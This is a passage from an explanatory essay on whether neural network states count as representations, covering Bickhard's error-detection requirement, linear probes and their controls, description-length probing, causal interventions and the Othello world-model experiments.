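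The circuit, which they also simulated, has concept units for "salt" and "sugar" at the top, and units for simpler concepts such as "looking", "white", "tasting" and "salty" at the bottom. The salt unit switches on when "looking" and "white" are active together, or when "tasting" and "salty" are. A connection back to itself can then keep it on. The salt and sugar units inhibit each other. Every bottom unit has two error units, one that fires when the bottom unit is active but shouldn't be, and one that fires when it should be active but isn't. The summed activity of all the error units inhibits the concept units.

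Suppose someone looks at white grains and the salt unit switches on. When they taste the grains, "tasting" becomes active but "salty" does not, so the error unit for the missing taste fires. If the grains taste sweet, an error unit for the unexpected taste can fire too. Together these signals reduce the salt unit's activity, and the sugar unit can take over. The circuit has dropped a mistaken classification without anyone supplying the right answer.

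Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya contrast this with a feed-forward network, in which signals pass once from input to output. Such a network might learn to estimate age from faces and label a young person with painted-on wrinkles as "old". They argue that this would not be a mistake for the network itself, because it may have learned only to detect wrinkles, which were present. The network made no assumption about a hidden property, such as actual age, that later evidence could contradict.

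The circuit shows that a system can register errors without an inner observer who looks at both the representation and the world. It is weaker evidence about where content comes from, because the two researchers chose the labels and designed the connections, and an error unit detects only that signals that should occur together did not. A powder that looked and tasted exactly like salt would not trigger the error units for looks and taste. The circuit could detect that mistake only if its connections included some other property of salt, such as its ability to preserve meat.

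### Being wrong and finding out

Critics of the requirement reply that a state can be wrong even if the system could never discover the error. *Error detection is not necessary for representation* supports this reply with visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. A natural explanation is that the visual system represents the lines as unequal. If the visual system can never correct this, the requirement rules out that explanation.

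A defender could answer that the person is the relevant system and detects the error with a ruler. But then the requirement must allow a part of a system to represent something even when only the whole system can detect the error. By the same reasoning, a single layer of a network could represent word class if the whole model could detect the layer's errors. This version is easier to satisfy and probably more sensible, though it no longer requires the part that represents something to detect its own errors.

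Hohwy and Kiefer's account of how a brain might infer what is around it includes two measures of misrepresentation, one that is "subjectively accessible" and one that depends on correspondence with the facts. The accessible measure is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. Suppose a quick glimpse leads a person's recognition process to put the chance that an animal is a horse at 90 percent, while their fuller model of the world, given the same glimpse, implies 50 percent. If a cow is the only alternative, the divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. If both figures were 90 percent, the divergence would be zero, even if the animal was a cow. An internal check can detect disagreement between two parts of a system, so it misses any mistake they share.

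A system can detect its own errors without knowing that it has representations. Bickhard's frog needs no concept of truth and no thoughts about its own states, since failing to reach the indicated state is enough for it to detect an error.

Bickhard's case against Fodor and Millikan is more vulnerable. Neither needs to claim that a frog compares its states with its evolutionary history or with what would happen in other circumstances. They explain what makes a state wrong, which is a separate question from how the frog might find out. Bickhard draws the same distinction in his own model, in which the frog never represents the conditions that make an indication true and learns that they were absent only from the outcome. A follower of Millikan could borrow that mechanism. Evolutionary history would give the state the content "fly", and the frog would learn that something had gone wrong when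 the expected outcome didn't occur.

Philosophers have defended views of the kind this objection describes, although the objection itself does not come from the published criticisms. *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms* combines biological functions with a mechanism that detects errors by checking whether representations cohere, and argues that such a mechanism lets the truth or falsity of a representation affect what the system does. Bickhard could answer that the frog is responding only to the missing outcome, and that the historical content still has no effect on what the frog does. Even if he is right, that is a reason to reject historical content, but it doesn't show that every representation must be open to checking.

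### Simple animals, deluded animals and smoke alarms

A bacterium swimming towards sugar tumbles when the sugar concentration falls. Bickhard describes this as a condition triggering an action, with no selection among indicated possibilities, so bacteria seem to fall outside his account. The frog's case is less clear. Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, quote a remark by Fodor that frogs can't tell flies from "bee-bees" (small metal pellets). Macbeth is sometimes startled by the mere appearance of a dagger, but he can recover from the error, and Fodor thought the frog could not.

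On Bickhard's model, the frog detects an error if swallowing a pellet doesn't produce the state that should follow a meal. If it does produce that state, the indication was true and the frog made no mistake, even if it later starves on a diet of pellets. A further objection, also not taken from the published debate, is that the model makes error detectable partly by limiting the content of the frog's representation to what the frog can check. A biologist who explains the frog's behaviour by saying that it mistook a pellet for a fly needs a richer content than the model provides.

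Bielecka and Marcinów (2017), in *Mental Misrepresentation in Non-human Psychopathology*, accept the requirement but find two problems in Bickhard's version. If a frog correctly identifies a fly but a bird snatches it first, the frog's action fails, so the indication was false on Bickhard's model. To defend that result, Bickhard would have to say that the frog had implicitly represented the absence of birds and of anything else that might have interfered. Bielecka and Marcinów find this biologically implausible and add that the frog would do better to ignore such failures and keep trying. They propose that the basic check is for consistency between sources of information, such as sight and hearing, rather than for the success of an action.

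The second problem concerns delusions. Suppose a dog constantly hallucinates a fly and has lost the ability to correct the error. If representing requires being able to detect errors, the dog isn't misrepresenting anything, which seems wrong. Bielecka and Marcinów answer that natural selection gave the dog a mechanism for catching such errors, and that the mechanism is now broken. This answer correctly counts the dog as misrepresenting, but it has serious drawbacks. It relies on evolutionary history, which Bickhard excluded, and the dog still can't detect its error. Only someone who knows what the damaged mechanism evolved to do could classify the dog's state as a misrepresentation.

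Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, suggests that error detection is too easy to achieve. The paper targets a theory of map-like representations that has error detection as one of its four conditions, not Bickhard's own account. Facchin describes a ceiling smoke alarm in a place where fires also release heavy toxic fumes that linger near the floor. The alarm can't sense these fumes, so its designers add a capacitor, which stores charge during a fire and keeps the alarm ringing afterwards. A longer fire produces more fumes and more charge, so the charge indicates the amount of fumes. The designers also add a timer that switches the alarm off unless heat expands a metal strip. If the smoke sensor reacts when there is no fire, the strip stays cool and the timer stops the ringing. The device has then corrected an error about the fumes, even though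 the capacitor is only a kind of battery. Facchin concludes that meeting the four conditions is not enough to make something a representation.

Bickhard can exclude this alarm because it doesn't select among possible actions and has no indication of how its own action should turn out. An ordinary thermostat is excluded for the same reasons. The alarm is harder for Bielecka and Marcinów to exclude, because the smoke sensor and the metal strip are two sources of information and the device acts on their disagreement. Bielecka and Miłkowski distinguish simple negative feedback from monitoring a model's accuracy against several sources, but counting sources isn't enough to exclude the alarm.

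Another of Facchin's examples comes closer to Bickhard's model. In a robot built by the engineer Simon Bovet, a small network for each sense compares that sense's current input with what would normally accompany the robot's movements and the input from its other senses. When the robot moves forward, for example, the visual scene should expand. Any mismatch helps drive the motors, and the robot learned to find a reward in a T-shaped maze. Facchin regards the units in these networks as mere detectors. Bickhard might well accept that the robot represents, since he expects artificial agents to develop representation in much the way that animals did. Artiga would go further, having argued in *Strong Liberal Representationalism* that many detectors are genuine representations because ascribing content to them helps explain behaviour and allows for misrepresentation. So whether the robot counts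 against the requirement depends on how common one already takes representation to be.

### Errors that a training program computes

Neural network training is an obvious counterexample to Bickhard's claim about learning. Suppose the next word in a text is "horse" and a language model gives it a probability of 0.2. The training program compares the prediction with the actual word, computes the error as −log₂ 0.2, or about 2.3 bits, and adjusts the weights. If the model would now give "horse" a probability of 0.3, the error has fallen to about 1.7 bits. The network has improved, but it never received either error value as an input.

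Bickhard holds that if a system cannot detect its own errors, any "learning" it does is "pre-formed or pre-designed". He regards trained networks as useful detectors, which could help a larger system set up its indications but do not represent anything for themselves. One defense is to count the training program as part of the system, since the combined system does detect errors. But that combined system no longer exists once engineers deploy the network without the program, and the network's activations for a given input are the same before and after.

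The other defence is that the designers supplied the standard of success. This is plausible for a network that learns from human labels, but less so for one that learns to predict the next word in a text, because its designers chose prediction as the goal but didn't decide what the word would be. If "pre-designed" covers every case in which a learner improves by a standard it doesn't apply itself, Bickhard's claim is true by definition and can't support his requirement.

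Bielecka and Miłkowski defend the narrower claim that learning from mistakes requires at least a rudimentary form of representation. In such learning, the growing accuracy of an agent's representations explains its growing success, whereas some control systems adjust themselves by simple feedback that isn't sensitive to content. This claim is more convincing, but it doesn't imply that representation requires learning, so it leaves open whether a state could represent something in a system that no longer learns. Bickhard still seems right that a system that has to correct itself, with no trainer or user to point out its mistakes, needs some internal sign of failure.

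Some recent work on language models uses the requirement in this more limited way. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, focuses on states whose failures are "recognized within the system's own organization", but accepts weaker notions of representation for other purposes. BERT's state at "waltzes" could qualify as a representation in a weaker sense, even though BERT could never discover the mistake. Researchers can look for such a state without deciding whether Bickhard is right, and they usually begin by training a probe.

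## Decoding experiments with probes

### Building a linear probe

In a probe for word class, let h be the activation at a word and y its label, which is 1 for a verb and 0 for a noun. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in h, using a list of weights w, adds a constant b, and turns the total into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)):

p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b)

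Training adjusts only w and b, while BERT's weights stay fixed. The loss for each word is −log₂ of the probability the probe gave to the correct label, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the steps. Take two training verbs with activations (2, 1) and (1, 0), and two nouns with activations (−1, 1) and (0, 2). If w and b start at zero, the probe gives every word a probability of 0.5, and the average loss is 1 bit. A standard training step adds (y − p)h to w for each word, and (y − p) to b. Here that means adding half of each verb's activation and subtracting half of each noun's, which gives w = (2, −1) and leaves b at 0. The first verb now scores 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, a probability of 0.95. The other verb gets 0.88, the nouns get 0.05 and 0.12, and the average loss falls to 0.13 bits. (In practice,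 training takes many smaller steps.)

The researchers then test the probe on words it was not trained on. Suppose these are two verbs at (1, 1) and (2, 2), and two nouns at (−1, 0) and (1, 1.5). The probe scores the verbs 0.73 and 0.88, and the nouns 0.12 and 0.62. With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies three of the four words correctly, but its AUROC is 1 because both verbs score higher than both nouns. The average loss is 0.56 bits, over four times the training loss.

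The held-out test matters because a linear probe with thousands of weights can separate a few hundred training examples almost perfectly even if their labels are random. As Harding explains, the held-out loss also gives a lower limit on the mutual information between activations and word class. The probe's expected loss is at least as large as the uncertainty about the class that remains once the activation is known. If nouns and verbs are equally common, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit, so a loss of 0.56 bits would mean that the activations carry at least 0.44 bits of information about word class. Four words are far too few for a real estimate, but the calculation is the same for a larger sample. A better probe could raise this limit and a worse one would lower it, with no change in the network.

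### A layer adds no information

A high score on held-out words shows that the activations carry information about word class. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the sentence already carried that information and processing cannot add any. This follows from the data-processing inequality: if a network computes h from an input x, then I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; x) for any property Y.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) argues that a network's activations normally hold as much information about a word's class as the sentence itself does. They can't hold more, because they are computed from the sentence. They can't hold less either, because a network like BERT almost never produces exactly the same activations for two different sentences, so in principle one could recover the sentence from the activations. This argument doesn't depend on what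 the network learned, so it also applies to a network with random weights. A perfect probe would therefore measure how far English sentences determine the class of their words, which is a fact about English.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to measure information should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complicated, because it gives the highest lower limit on the amount of information. On this view, a probe that finds word class in the activations is no different from one that learns to work it out from them. But they doubt the value of probing if this is all it measures, and they suggest studying how *easily* a probe can extract a property.

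The second conclusion is the one that matters for the "waltzes" explanation, which requires BERT itself to have worked out a word class. If a probe has to do the grammatical analysis, the researchers have built a parser and attached it to BERT. Most controls on probes are designed to determine how much of this analysis the network had already done.

### Probes that memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, using newspaper text in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. These tags follow no grammatical pattern, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang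 define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang trained a linear probe on ELMo's first layer. It predicted the real tags with 97.2 percent accuracy and the random ones with 71.2 percent, a selectivity of 26.0 points. They also trained a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network, with 1,000 units in its middle layer. It scored 97.3 percent on the real tags but also 92.8 percent on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. When they cut its middle layer to 10 units, it still scored 97.2 percent on the real tags, and its selectivity rose to 16.6 points.

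Another comparison used an untrained network, which mixed ELMo's word vectors (lists of numbers that each stand for a word regardless of context) through random weights. A linear probe was almost as accurate on this network as on ELMo's trained second layer (96.3 versus 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was much lower (20.6 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang infer that word identity is harder to read from the trained layer, so a probe there has to rely more on something that ELMo learned.

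Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, since the best solution to a control task is a lookup table. They question why a good probe should be bad at this, when people learn much of their language by memorising words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read a network with random weights instead of a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, which makes selectivity a poor general measure of a probe's power. Selectivity is still useful for interpreting a probe's results, because if a probe does almost as well on random tags as on real ones, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence that the network had sorted words by class.

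Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether a probe could succeed just by detecting an activation's position in the reasoning and predicting the usual success rate at that position. The researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on the other, so position alone doesn't explain their success.

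Shuffling labels can also expose a mistake in the procedure. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) were almost 100 percent accurate, while probes trained on labels shuffled between sequences stayed at 50 percent. If the probes trained on shuffled labels had also scored well, something other than parity would have been producing the result.

### The cost of getting the answer

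Hewitt and Liang had to choose the size of the probe by hand. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) instead measure how much effort it takes to decode with a probe. They imagine that Alice has activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

In the version they call online coding, Alice sends the first few labels without any compression. Both of them then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far before each further block. With K possible labels and a first block of t₁ examples, the total length is

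L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | activations in block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probe after training on the first i blocks. Suppose Alice has eight noun-verb labels to send. The first two cost 1 bit each. If the probe then gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 for each of the next two words, those cost 0.32 bits each, and if it gives 0.95 for the last four, they cost 0.07 bits each. The total is about 2.9 bits instead of 8. If there were no pattern to find, the probe would stay near 0.5 and save nothing. A probe that eventually became just as accurate, but only after seeing far more examples, would produce a longer code.

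Voita and Titov applied this measure to ELMo's first layer, with the larger kind of probe that had shown low selectivity. Accuracy was 97.5 percent on real tags and 91.9 percent on random ones, but the code lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. On the word vectors below that layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3 against 93.7 percent), but their code was still longer (302 against 173 kilobits). A second method, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights as well as the labels, gave similar results. The measure also separates trained networks from untrained ones. In another part-of-speech experiment, accuracy was 97.8 percent on a trained layer and 95.7 percent on an untrained one, with code lengths of 192 and 294 kilobits.

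Pimentel and colleagues called for studying how easily a property can be extracted from a representation, and description length is probably the best available measure of this. It also makes it harder to mistake the probe's own computation for information in the layer. But description length depends on the kind of probe and the data, and a short code doesn't identify which property the probe detects. If most of the verbs in a dataset ended in "-ed" and the nouns did not, a part-of-speech probe that detected only the ending would produce a very short code.

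### Other properties that give the same answer

A probe learns whatever best predicts the labels, even if that is only correlated with the intended property. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied this problem in probes that predict whether a model will answer a factual question correctly. Researchers often test such probes on a mixture of easy questions and questions about events after the model's training data ends. The model gets most of the easy questions right and most of the others wrong, so a probe can succeed by detecting whether a question mentions 2025.

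Kazei added obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. The model often gets these questions wrong even though the answers were probably in its training data. Kazei then compared each probe with classifiers that had no access to the activations. These classifiers used the question's wording, length and subject, and one also received a label for whether the question was well known, obscure or about recent events.

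On Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, the probe for correct answers beat the best of these classifiers by 2.4 percentage points overall but did 2.5 points worse on the obscure questions. Both differences are within the noise, so for this model the probe may have detected little more than how hard the question looked. The same method did find a signal separating refusals from wrong answers, with the probe beating the best classifier by 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and by 16.3 points on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

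Probes sometimes pass this kind of test more clearly. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), researchers trained probes to identify which capabilities a user's request calls for and tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes were right 79 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for the stronger text classifiers. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) describes probes that classify the steps in a model's reasoning. These probes beat text classifiers overall, but the classifiers were slightly better at spotting steps that break a problem into parts, because models introduce those steps with stock phrases.

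By the data-processing inequality, an activation contains no more information about a property than the text it was computed from, so a good enough text classifier could always match the probe. The strength of the comparison therefore depends on the classifier used. If the probe beats a simple one, the network has put the property into a form that is easier to decode than the raw text, or at least the probe isn't relying on the cues that classifier could use.

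Testing the probe on new kinds of data without retraining it shows whether it relies on cues peculiar to one dataset. Kazei moved the correct-answer probes between three sets of questions. On Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, the probe kept 81 percent of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. The advantage collapsed for the Qwen and Gemma models, so their probes had mostly learned features of a particular question set. Successful transfer is stronger evidence than a good score on one dataset, but it doesn't rule out a cue that all the datasets share. For example, if all three sets include questions about famous subjects, and models know more about those subjects, a probe that detects fame will transfer too.

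### Predicting whether code will work

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (June 2026) gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each activation. The model's first attempt passed the tests on 178 of them. Di Cicco saved the activation at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any code, and trained a linear probe on these activations to predict whether the code would pass.

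The study repeated the experiment on 50 random splits, with 80 percent of the tasks for training and 20 percent for testing. It chose the layer using only the training tasks, because picking the layer with the best test score would have inflated the result. The average AUROC was 0.881.

One obvious shortcut is prompt length, which alone predicts success with an AUROC of 0.657. To control for it, Di Cicco fitted a straight line relating each of the 2,560 numbers to prompt length and subtracted the line's prediction. For instance, if a number tends to rise by 0.01 for every extra token, the procedure subtracts 1 more from it for a prompt 100 tokens longer. A probe trained on the remaining values still reached an AUROC of 0.842.

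Subtracting a linear fit to prompt length could leave nonlinear effects of length in the activations. But Di Cicco also trained three nonlinear models on prompt length alone, and none scored above 0.657. So prompt length is far from enough to explain the result, even allowing for nonlinear effects.

A more serious possibility is that the probe may only be detecting task difficulty. The tasks came in easy, medium and hard tiers, and the study didn't compare the probe with a classifier that knew the tier. As an invented example, suppose the model passed 120 of 150 easy tasks, 45 of 150 medium ones and 13 of 144 hard ones, which adds up to the real total of 178. A detector that knew only the tier would then have an AUROC of about 0.83, almost the same as the probe's 0.842. The detector's real AUROC might be much lower, but without it we can't tell whether the probe found anything more specific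 than difficulty.

The state might instead track the topic of the task, since a model may be good at sorting lists and bad at geometry. It might also track the problem's format or its resemblance to problems in the training data. Some of these would be interesting discoveries about the model. For example, a state that tracks how familiar a problem is might help warn a developer before the model fails. But it would represent familiarity, not the code's correctness. This is a practical case of the disjunction problem, because the labels don't distinguish between two properties that nearly always occur together.

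Comparing several attempts at the same problem can control for difficulty. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, did this with six diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a partly blank text. Their probes ranked passing attempts above failing ones for the same problem, with best AUROCs from about 0.68 to 0.82 across the models. On pairs of programs that differed only by a small edit, such as "<=" instead of "<", a probe on one model reached 0.67 on one set of problems and 0.69 on another. These results are weaker than Di Cicco's, but neither task difficulty nor a general difference in style easily explains them.

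Miglani and colleagues' probes don't settle what Di Cicco's probe was measuring, though, because they read activations from the code itself. Di Cicco's probe read the end of the prompt, where the activation is the same for every attempt at a task. It would give all of those attempts the same score, so it can only rank tasks, not predict which attempts will pass. A better control would check whether the probe predicts Qwen's failures more accurately than it predicts another model's failures on the same tasks. If it did equally well on both, it would probably be measuring how hard the tasks are for models in general.

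### A sum that the network computes and ignores

Even a probe that passes every control might read something that makes no difference to the network's output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, prove that this can happen by constructing a network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. It has three internal units:

- the first computes i + j
- the second computes i + j + k
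- the third computes k

The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the network's answer is just the value of the second unit.

Given 1, 2 and 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the network correctly outputs 6. The network does not add the first two numbers and then add the third to the result, as a person would, although probes seem to confirm that it does. They can read i + j from the first unit and k from the third without error. A simple probe is enough, and it will work on any new numbers, because the first unit's value is the sum itself. But if someone replaces the 3 in the first unit with 9, its value for the inputs 4, 5 and 6, the output is still 6. If the network added the third number to the first unit's value, it would output 12.

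By Baker and colleagues' criteria, the first unit carries information about i + j in a usable format but fails the requirement of a causal effect. It also fails Harding's requirement of use. Trained networks also hold readable information that has no detectable role. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge how the meanings of two sentences are related, then probed it for the relation between matching phrases in the two sentences. For the phrase they examined most closely, probes detected the relation at nearly every location tested, and measuring selectivity instead of accuracy made no real difference. Interventions showed that the information affected the output at only a few of those locations.

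### When a probe fails

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as inappropriate to treat a failed probe as evidence that the network lacks the information. A probe's loss sets only a lower limit on how much information the network has, and a lower limit of zero is compatible with any amount.

A probe may miss information because of the format in which a layer encodes it. Suppose a layer marks verbs with the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and nouns with (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two classes. Training a linear probe on equal numbers of each leaves its weights w at (0, 0) and the loss at 1 bit, as if the activations were unrelated to word class. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every verb and −1 for every noun, so the activations contain the full bit of information about word class. Real networks show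 signs of this problem. When Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo for which word each word in a sentence grammatically depends on, a multilayer perceptron got 92.3 percent right and a simpler probe 89.0 percent. They suggest that the simpler probe couldn't reach some of the information about sentence structure, although this is hard to confirm because the perceptron is also good at memorising.

Training can also fail to find a pattern that the probe could in principle use. Pimentel and colleagues compared probes on a multilingual version of BERT with probes on fastText, whose word vectors ignore context. They trained 50 probes for each comparison and kept the best. BERT's activations determine which word they belong to, so they must contain at least as much information about part of speech as the word alone. In Turkish, however, the best probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about part of speech,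 while the best probe on fastText left only 0.23. The shortfall must therefore come from the probe or its training data.

Sometimes there are too few examples to train a probe. Di Cicco also wanted to know whether a probe could detect a successful repair from the change in an activation between a failed attempt and the next one. Of the 266 tasks that the model failed at first, it repaired only 14 on the next try. That is not enough to find a direction among 2,560 numbers, and Di Cicco draws no conclusion. The information may also be somewhere the researchers didn't look. Di Cicco's probes covered the last eight layers at one token, so a failure there would have left the other 28 layers and every other token untested.

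Researchers can make a failure more informative by ruling out some of these causes. They can try a nonlinear probe as well. *Refit the Probe* did this, and the nonlinear probe recovered nothing extra in the cases where the linear probe had found little. Researchers can also check that the same kind of probe, with the same number of examples, succeeds on a property known to be readable at that layer. These results would support the claim that the original property is hard to read there, but not that the information is missing. By the data-processing argument, if the input determines the property and different inputs produce different activations, then the information is in the activations whether or not a probe can find it.

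## Experiments that change the internal state

A probe can show that activations carry information about a property, but the network may never use that information, as with i + j in the adding network. To test whether it does, researchers change an activation and observe what happens to the output. Harding organises such experiments around three criteria. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it (Information), if the network uses that information to perform a task (Use), and if they could in principle misrepresent the property (Misrepresentation). Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts the same criteria to decide when activations count as representations.

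### Ablate, modify and correct

Harding divides the network at the activation under study. The part before it, the encoder, turns an input s into the activation h(s), and the part after it, the decoder, turns h(s) into the output. An intervention is a function a that replaces h(s) with a(h(s)) before the decoder runs. Harding also specifies a task, which is a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is.

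Suppose the task is to choose the next word after "The man with the children", and the property is whether the subject is singular or plural. The subject is "man", so "is" would be right and "are" wrong. A probe that correctly identifies the property on held-out sentences establishes Information. Use and Misrepresentation depend on how the decoder reads the activation. Nobody can observe this directly, so Harding uses probes in the decoder's place. Each probe must be accurate and a plausible guess at how the decoder works. For example, it might have to be linear and no larger than necessary. Harding's conditions apply to every such probe, but in practice researchers would train several and treat them as a sample.

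Let the activation be (2, 1), and let one probe with weights (2, −1) stand in for the decoder. Its score is 3, which gives "singular" a probability of 95 percent. A second probe reads the tense of the sentence from the second number alone. Harding defines three interventions:

- *Ablate* makes every stand-in less certain about the property, as measured by the entropy of its prediction. Changing (2, 1) to (0.5, 1) lowers the probability of "singular" to 50 percent and raises the entropy from 0.28 bits to 1 bit.
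- *Modify* moves every stand-in's prediction closer to a label that the researcher chooses, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Changing (2, 1) to (−1, 1) gives "plural" a probability of 95 percent, and the divergence from a certain "plural" falls from 4.4 bits to 0.07.
- *Correct* is a modify intervention in which the chosen label is the true one.

All three must also leave the predictions about every other property almost unchanged, which Harding calls the control condition. Both edits above meet this condition for tense, because the second number stays at 1.

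The test for Use is to ablate the property and check whether the output gets worse in the expected way. If the model gave "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent before the edit, and gives them 50 percent each afterwards, it was using the subject's grammatical number. If it gives "was" 99 percent and "were" 1 percent after the edit, the output may also be worse, but the verb is still singular, so the edit probably disturbed the tense instead.

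The test for Misrepresentation starts with a case where the model makes an error. Suppose the activation is (−1, 1), perhaps because "children" is the nearest noun, and the model wrongly prefers "are". A correct intervention moves the activation to (2, 1). If "is" then becomes more probable, the original activation misrepresented the number of the subject. Making BERT's activation at "waltzes" resemble a noun's, as proposed earlier, is also a correct intervention.

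### A network trained on Othello games

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, October 2022) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, on a small language model trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player must know the current colour of each disc, which can change many times during a game.

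The model had eight layers, with 512 numbers in each activation, and learned to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game only as a list of squares, with no information about the board, the colours or the rules. On new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. To test whether it had memorised the games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. That copy's error rate on the full range of games was only 0.02 percent.

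Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes had error rates above 20 percent at every layer. Nonlinear probes had an error rate of only 1.7 percent at the best layer, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained network. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the probe itself might have learned the rules of Othello and computed the board from the list of moves.

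To settle this, Li and colleagues edited the activations. Suppose a square holds a white disc and they want the network to continue as if the disc were black. They keep the probe's weights fixed and calculate how its loss for the altered board B′ depends on each number in the activation x. Then they shift the activation to reduce the loss:

x′ = x − α ∂L(probe(x), B′)/∂x

where α sets the size of the step. Training a probe changes the probe to fit the activation, while this procedure changes the activation to fit the probe. In Harding's terms it approximates a modify intervention, although it uses only one stand-in and has no separate check on other properties.

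Editing a single layer was not enough. In one example from Li and colleagues, the next layer restored the disc's original colour. Later layers also use the activations at earlier moves, which the edit had not changed. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at each later layer, and the restoration stopped.

They measured the effect by counting errors in the predicted moves. If the altered board allowed eight legal moves, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out, so seven right out of eight counted as two errors. Over 1,000 positions, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edits and 0.12 after, both judged against the altered board.

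For another 1,000 altered boards, which could never arise in a legal game, the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is stronger because no training game passed through these positions, so remembered continuations can't easily explain why the network predicted the right moves. The edits also remove most of the doubt about the probe. If the board existed only in the probe's calculations, there would be no reason to expect the network's predictions to change this way.

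### What later studies changed

Li and colleagues concluded that the network encodes the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had done poorly because of the labels. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than its colour. Linear probes reached an accuracy of 99.6 percent with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with 75 percent for the colours. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, so colour has the same diagonal pattern as the verb and noun activations in the earlier example, which no straight line could separate.

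The new labels also made the edits much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed direction to the activations, such as the one for "mine", instead of adjusting all 512 numbers step by step. Flipping a disc this way reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. Because the intervention is so simple, the editing procedure itself is unlikely to explain these reductions.

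*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests whether the model holds a second copy of the board. The researchers trained a linear probe for each square after the fifth layer, removed the directions it used from the activations, and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4 percent to 33 percent, which is chance for three labels, so that layer has no second linear copy. A nonlinear copy could still exist. Harding notes that nonlinear probes have recovered other properties after a similar removal.

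*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports training seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, to predict Othello moves. It concludes that all seven learned the board layout and that the models' board features were very similar. This makes it unlikely that the original finding was peculiar to one small network.

How a network was trained still matters. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports a result by Vafa and colleagues about a version of the Othello network trained on championship games instead of random ones. Two different openings can lead to the same board, so the same next moves are legal after both, but the championship network predicted a move after one opening and not after the other. It seems to have relied partly on the sequence of moves, so the claim that "the Othello network represents the board" is about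 the network trained on random games.

Cao and colleagues also trained linear probes on that network to tell legal moves from illegal ones. The probes could distinguish moves to an occupied square, moves that trap nothing and moves made out of turn. Changing the network's board state changes the moves it predicts, which is evidence that the network uses that state. Cao and colleagues leave the same test of the rule-violation states for future work.

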